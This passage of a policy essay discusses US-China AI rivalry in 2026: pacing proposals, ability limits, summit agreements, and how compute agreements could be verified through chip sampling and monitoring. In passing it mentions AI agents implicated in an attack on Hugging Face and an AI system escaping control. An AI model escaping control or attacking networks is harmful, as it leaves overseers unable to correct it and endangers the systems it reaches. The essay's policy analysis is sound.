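The Soviet examples support the best objection to ChinaTalk's verdict, which is that a government racing in secret would also publish plans about hospitals and factories. The more likely a racing government would be to keep quiet, the less official silence should reassure an outsider.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that China is secretly racing to superintelligence. The analyst also thinks China's plans would omit superintelligence 70% of the time if it were racing and 95% of the time if it were not. If the plans don't mention superintelligence, the analyst should lower the 30% estimate only to 24%.

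A giant state computing project is much harder to hide. If the chance of finding no sign of one is 20% when China is racing and 95% when it is not, finding nothing should lower the estimate again, to about 6%. But a shortage of chips weakens this test. If the shortage raised the 20% to 60%, the estimate would fall only to about 17%. American export controls may slow China down, but they also make it harder to tell whether China is racing.

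Some people think that intentions matter little because they can change faster than capabilities. Xi could order a crash programme next month, and the engineers, power stations and chip factories that China needs to put AI into every industry would also be useful for building superintelligence. An American planner who waited for China's official statements to change could lose crucial months.

This is a good argument for watching China closely and keeping some lead, but not for racing, because China could make the same argument about the United States with more justification. American companies have more compute and better models, and their leaders talk openly about superintelligence. If both governments reason this way, they are in a security dilemma.

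### Talking a race into existence

China's government may not be racing now, but American behaviour could change that. Grace Werner warned in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (2024) that describing AI as a struggle between "us" and "them" wins support from the US government but gives China a reason to join a risky race. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which a cornered China responds to tighter controls from Washington by looking for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan.

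Some effects are already visible, on a small scale. In July 2025 the policy researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published *Winning the Race*. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant said the document's opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. An essay on the website of Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a university in Beijing, argues that when countries see AI as a contest, sharing information becomes politically sensitive and cooperation on risks becomes a lower priority.

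*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post that Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September. Liu writes code that makes AI run faster on chips, and he expects AI to match him at this within a year. He says he continues because other companies would build the models anyway, which leaves him "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also wants to keep the best AI out of Anthropic's hands, writing that Anthropic's control of it would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

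The Manhattan Project began out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Liu Shengyu has the same fear about an American company and powerful AI. Liu is only one engineer, and he wants to give powerful AI away, not help his government dominate anyone. But Zhang found overwhelming support for him on Chinese technology forums and sympathetic coverage in the press, including a state-owned outlet. She writes that Chinese technologists long believed they shared their American colleagues' hopes for the technology, and are now discovering that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War.

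## Can rivals slow down without giving up the lead?

In 2026 many people who build frontier AI called for slowing its development. The usual reply was that China would then take the lead, so some who wanted a slowdown designed plans to keep the United States ahead. This made the plans easier to defend in Washington, but it also made them harder for the Chinese government to accept.

### An open letter and a three-step plan

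On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. If the effort is international, no country has to slow down alone. Governments would still have to decide when to use the tools.

Dario Amodei's September essay turned the idea of pacing into a plan with three steps:

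1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei considers the evaluators essential for checking any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's staff. Anthropic could admit them without anyone else's agreement. Companies need government help to coordinate, partly because competitors that agree to hold back products may be breaking antitrust law.

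Coordination with China was the last step, and it was conditional on export controls. In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. He also wanted Washington to stop smuggling and prevent Chinese companies from renting computing power in other countries, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He repeated both proposals in November, writing that the United States should pursue coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

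The Toda Peace Institute, a research institute in Tokyo, objects to bringing in the rest of the world only later. It argues that if frontier AI is as dangerous as Amodei believes, a coalition of democracies can't govern it alone. It wants the United Nations General Assembly to start work on verification before the next major leap in AI's abilities. Eventually, it wants a body with wider legitimacy to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. More countries might accept rules made this way, but the General Assembly can't force its members to obey them, and an agreement that the United States and China ignored would leave out nearly all frontier AI.

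### Opposite complaints from Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected a slowdown within two days of Amodei's essay. He dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a conspiracy to give China an advantage, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Chinese state media called the same warnings "fearmongering" meant to give the United States an advantage.

China's commerce ministry said the essay showed that Washington wanted "technological hegemony" in AI. Stan remarks that the ministry was treating one executive's personal essay as American policy. Chinese researchers quoted in the state-run Global Times were more specific. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said Amodei accepted that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation, yet wanted to restrict China's chips, computing power and models, and openly sought to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of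 Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

A slowdown can't give both countries an advantage over each other, but each complaint fits a different version of it. Suppose the leading country is six months ahead, and chip controls hold its rival to half the leader's speed. If neither copies the other, the gap after a year depends on what they agree:

| Agreement | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Gap after a year |
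|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Each country halves its own speed | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Both accept a ceiling of half the leader's full speed | 6 | 6 | 6 |

(All figures are in months of progress at the leader's full speed.)

If both countries accept the same speed limit on AI development, only the leader has to slow down, because a shortage of chips already holds the rival to that speed. This is what Trump fears. If each country instead halves its own speed, the rival slows down too and still falls three months further behind, which Beijing objects to.

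Under equal cuts, China would nevertheless be nine months behind the United States, instead of 12 with no agreement. This supports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that China discusses guardrails only because the United States is ahead. But China would do even better if the United States slowed down alone. Chip controls therefore give Washington leverage only if China believes that American companies won't slow down unless China does too, and public calls for those companies to slow down may weaken that belief.

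Washington could make a better offer by easing the controls as part of an agreement. If both countries then worked at half the leader's full speed, the gap would stay at six months, and China would gain chips in return for accepting inspections. Amodei's plan rules this out. Caution is reasonable because chips delivered under an agreement would still be in China if it collapsed.

An agreement that keeps one side behind can work for a while. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan limited their largest warships in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan accepted the smallest share, partly because it could not afford to outbuild the Americans, but many of its naval officers resented it. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. This fits the prediction that China won't accept permanent second place, but it suggests that a temporary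 agreement might last long enough to be useful.

### Oversight without a speed limit

On September 29 Trump hosted the heads of the big AI companies at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the president's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei welcomed the accord because it favoured steps like his embedded evaluators. Trump accepted some of the oversight in the pacing plan, but not the slower pace.

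In November Amodei asked Congress to require frontier companies to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and let evaluators in. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company that built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

The wait is meant to slow an intelligence explosion. If each model takes three months to train and needs its predecessor's help to build, a company that never waited could finish about four generations a year. With a 90-day wait it could finish two, and with the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted, about three and a half. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because the company's researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait.

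*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception to the plan outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to write rules that suited itself. Sacks has a point, since a large company can afford audits and evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. But a rule can suit Anthropic and still make AI safer, and the 60- to 90-day wait would also delay Anthropic's work.

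The proposals may do better in the next Congress. Democrats will control both houses from January, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0*. Trump could still veto a bill, and an American law would not bind Chinese laboratories operating in China.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested a different kind of limit on November 30. Laboratories would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and a laboratory would have to show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

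The proposed measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. It is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the words that come next. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 by publishing his company's figures and offering to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that a limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. This training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text.

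A limit on ability affects the leader first. The company or country behind can keep improving until it reaches the same limit, so a long delay there would erase the lead. Altman and Brockman's plan could therefore shrink the lead more than the common ceiling on speed in the table, which leaves the gap at six months. A leader with better safeguards would lose less of its lead, because it could move on sooner.

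### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The September meeting produced written commitments to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to a channel for incidents. The next exchange was due in November. The two countries' armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). The Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) found no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought regular contact between officials could stop problems from escalating.

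Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or how much each side would tell the other. On November 17 it was still unclear who would staff it and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government also can't warn its rival about an incident it doesn't know about. OpenAI was slow to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face, and a warning sent after it made the connection would have come too late.

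Bessent described the American aims in a speech on November 10. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that he made no commitment to slow AI down. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

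On November 16, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions again. The new measures also covered data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. In September, Amodei had asked for such restrictions. Washington was therefore pursuing both the talks and the tighter controls in his approach to China, but it still rejected the slowdown that was supposed to go with them.

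After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said the two leaders had agreed on guardrails, but he gave no details. Some reports called the guardrails "minimum" and others "joint". According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the leaders discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition, so it is unclear whether they meant machines that surpass people or AI in general, which Trump also calls "super intelligence".

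Bessent was more specific the next day, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", and that their rivalry would not affect this. In the same interview he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

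The military agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, Voice of America reported. In China's published account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is one leader's broad appeal, and it does not mention military operations. The Biden White House published a narrower commitment in November 2024, announcing that Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

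Bessent's version would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but its value depends on details that neither government has published. For example, a person could be involved in a decision but have only ten seconds to approve a target chosen by a machine, which would give them little control over it.

Neither government appears to have published any result from the November dialogue by December 5. The dialogue may have been held in private, or the Shenzhen summit may have replaced it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

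### What a binding agreement would need

Neither country has promised to develop AI more slowly. To make such a promise binding, they would need to limit something they could count, inspect it, and decide in advance what would happen if one of them cheated. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it.

Chips are the easiest thing to count. California's law on frontier models covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 100,000 of them would take about 29 days to do that many. With 10,000 chips it would take about nine and a half months, and with 1,000 about eight years. A country that wanted to cheat quickly would need a very large data centre. One with 100,000 H100s uses about 150 megawatts of electricity,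 and satellites can photograph its buildings and cooling equipment.

But a fixed limit would weaken over time. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, after two years a cheat could train an equally good model with a ninth of the compute. The two countries would have to keep lowering the limit. They would also need rules about research and about how companies run finished models, because a data centre full of automated researchers could make rapid progress without a large training run.

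Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to inspect AI training. Chips would occasionally store a record of the model they were training, developers would keep logs of their training runs, and inspectors would check that the two matched. Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If a country secretly used 10,000 of its million registered chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who picked 300 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10,000.

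Inspections work only for chips the inspectors know about, so an agreement would have to start with an honest count of the chips each country already owned. Smuggling makes that harder in China, because a Chinese company has little reason to declare chips it bought in violation of American rules. An amnesty might help, but Washington would have to forgive the smuggling it is now trying to stop.

Inspections also have to protect secrets. Neither government would let the other's inspectors work inside its best laboratories, the way Amodei's evaluators do at Anthropic, because they might leave with the means to copy a model. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues examine how to avoid this and find that states could eventually rely on six largely independent methods, including security features built into chips, separate devices that monitor chips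 from outside, and programmes to protect whistleblowers. If one method failed, the others might still detect cheating.

Baker and colleagues warn that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested some of the technology needed for verification. They also limit their study to work that uses thousands of advanced chips, so a small secret project might escape notice. The two governments could start by declaring their largest data centres and letting satellites and visitors confirm them. This would need little new technology, but proving what the chips inside were doing would be much harder.

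Altman and Brockman's limit would be harder still to verify between rival states. Inspectors can count chips from outside a laboratory, but they can't measure a model's perplexity without access to the model. One advantage of a limit on ability is that it wouldn't weaken as training became more efficient.

Finally, the countries would need to respond to cheating quickly enough to matter. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their medium-range land-based missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty, but did not leave it until 2019. Countries could not take five years to respond to a breach of an AI agreement, because a country that secretly broke it might catch up with the leader within a year.

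The simplest response to a breach would be to end the agreement and start racing again. Cutting off chips would hurt a country that still depended on imports, but China is trying to end its dependence on them. Sabotage, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, would be quicker and much more dangerous. Governments could also agree on smaller penalties for smaller breaches, such as extra inspections after a late declaration, so that a clerical error didn't restart the race.

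### Comparing forms of restraint

Pacing is one of several ways for rivals to hold back. A moratorium stops frontier development for a time, a statutory ban outlaws certain kinds of AI in one country, and joint safety research leaves the speed of development alone. They make different demands on the country that is ahead and the country that is behind:

| Form of restraint | Demand on the country ahead | Demand on the country behind |
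|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Give up some speed, and some of its lead if the other doesn't slow down | Catch up more slowly, or change nothing if it is already below the limit |
| Moratorium | Stop before reaching the prize | Stop in second place and stay there while the moratorium lasts |
| Statutory ban by the country ahead | Stop its own companies from doing work that others may continue | None, unless it passes a similar law |
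| Joint safety research | Share methods that might also improve its rival's models | Reveal weaknesses in its own models |

A moratorium is easier to check than pacing in one respect, because any large new training run would be a violation. Under pacing, inspectors would have to judge whether a run was too big or came too soon. A moratorium could let people keep the AI they already use, so both countries would give up less. But it would also preserve the leader's advantage in existing models, which the country behind might find intolerable. In models of a moratorium, the country behind may keep racing even when the leader would prefer to stop.

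Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, but it has not become law. They want to outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and to pause advanced AI development in the meantime. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Reason. A ban would be a more credible promise to slow down than a speech, since Congress would have to vote again to undo it, but it would not bind China.

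Congress could spare American companies from having to stop alone by making a ban take effect only when China adopted a matching one. But the ban would then lose its main advantage over a treaty, which is that one country can adopt it without having to trust or inspect another.

Of these four forms, joint safety research demands the least of either country and is the closest to what Washington and Beijing have begun to discuss. The leading country has a selfish reason to share some safety methods with its rival, since a Chinese system that escaped control could attack American networks too. Tests of whether a model can help with a biological weapon seem safer to share than methods for making agents more reliable, which would also make them better workers and hackers. But better tests don't give either country more time, and a government that found a dangerous model in its own country would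 still have to decide whether to hold it back while its rival went ahead.
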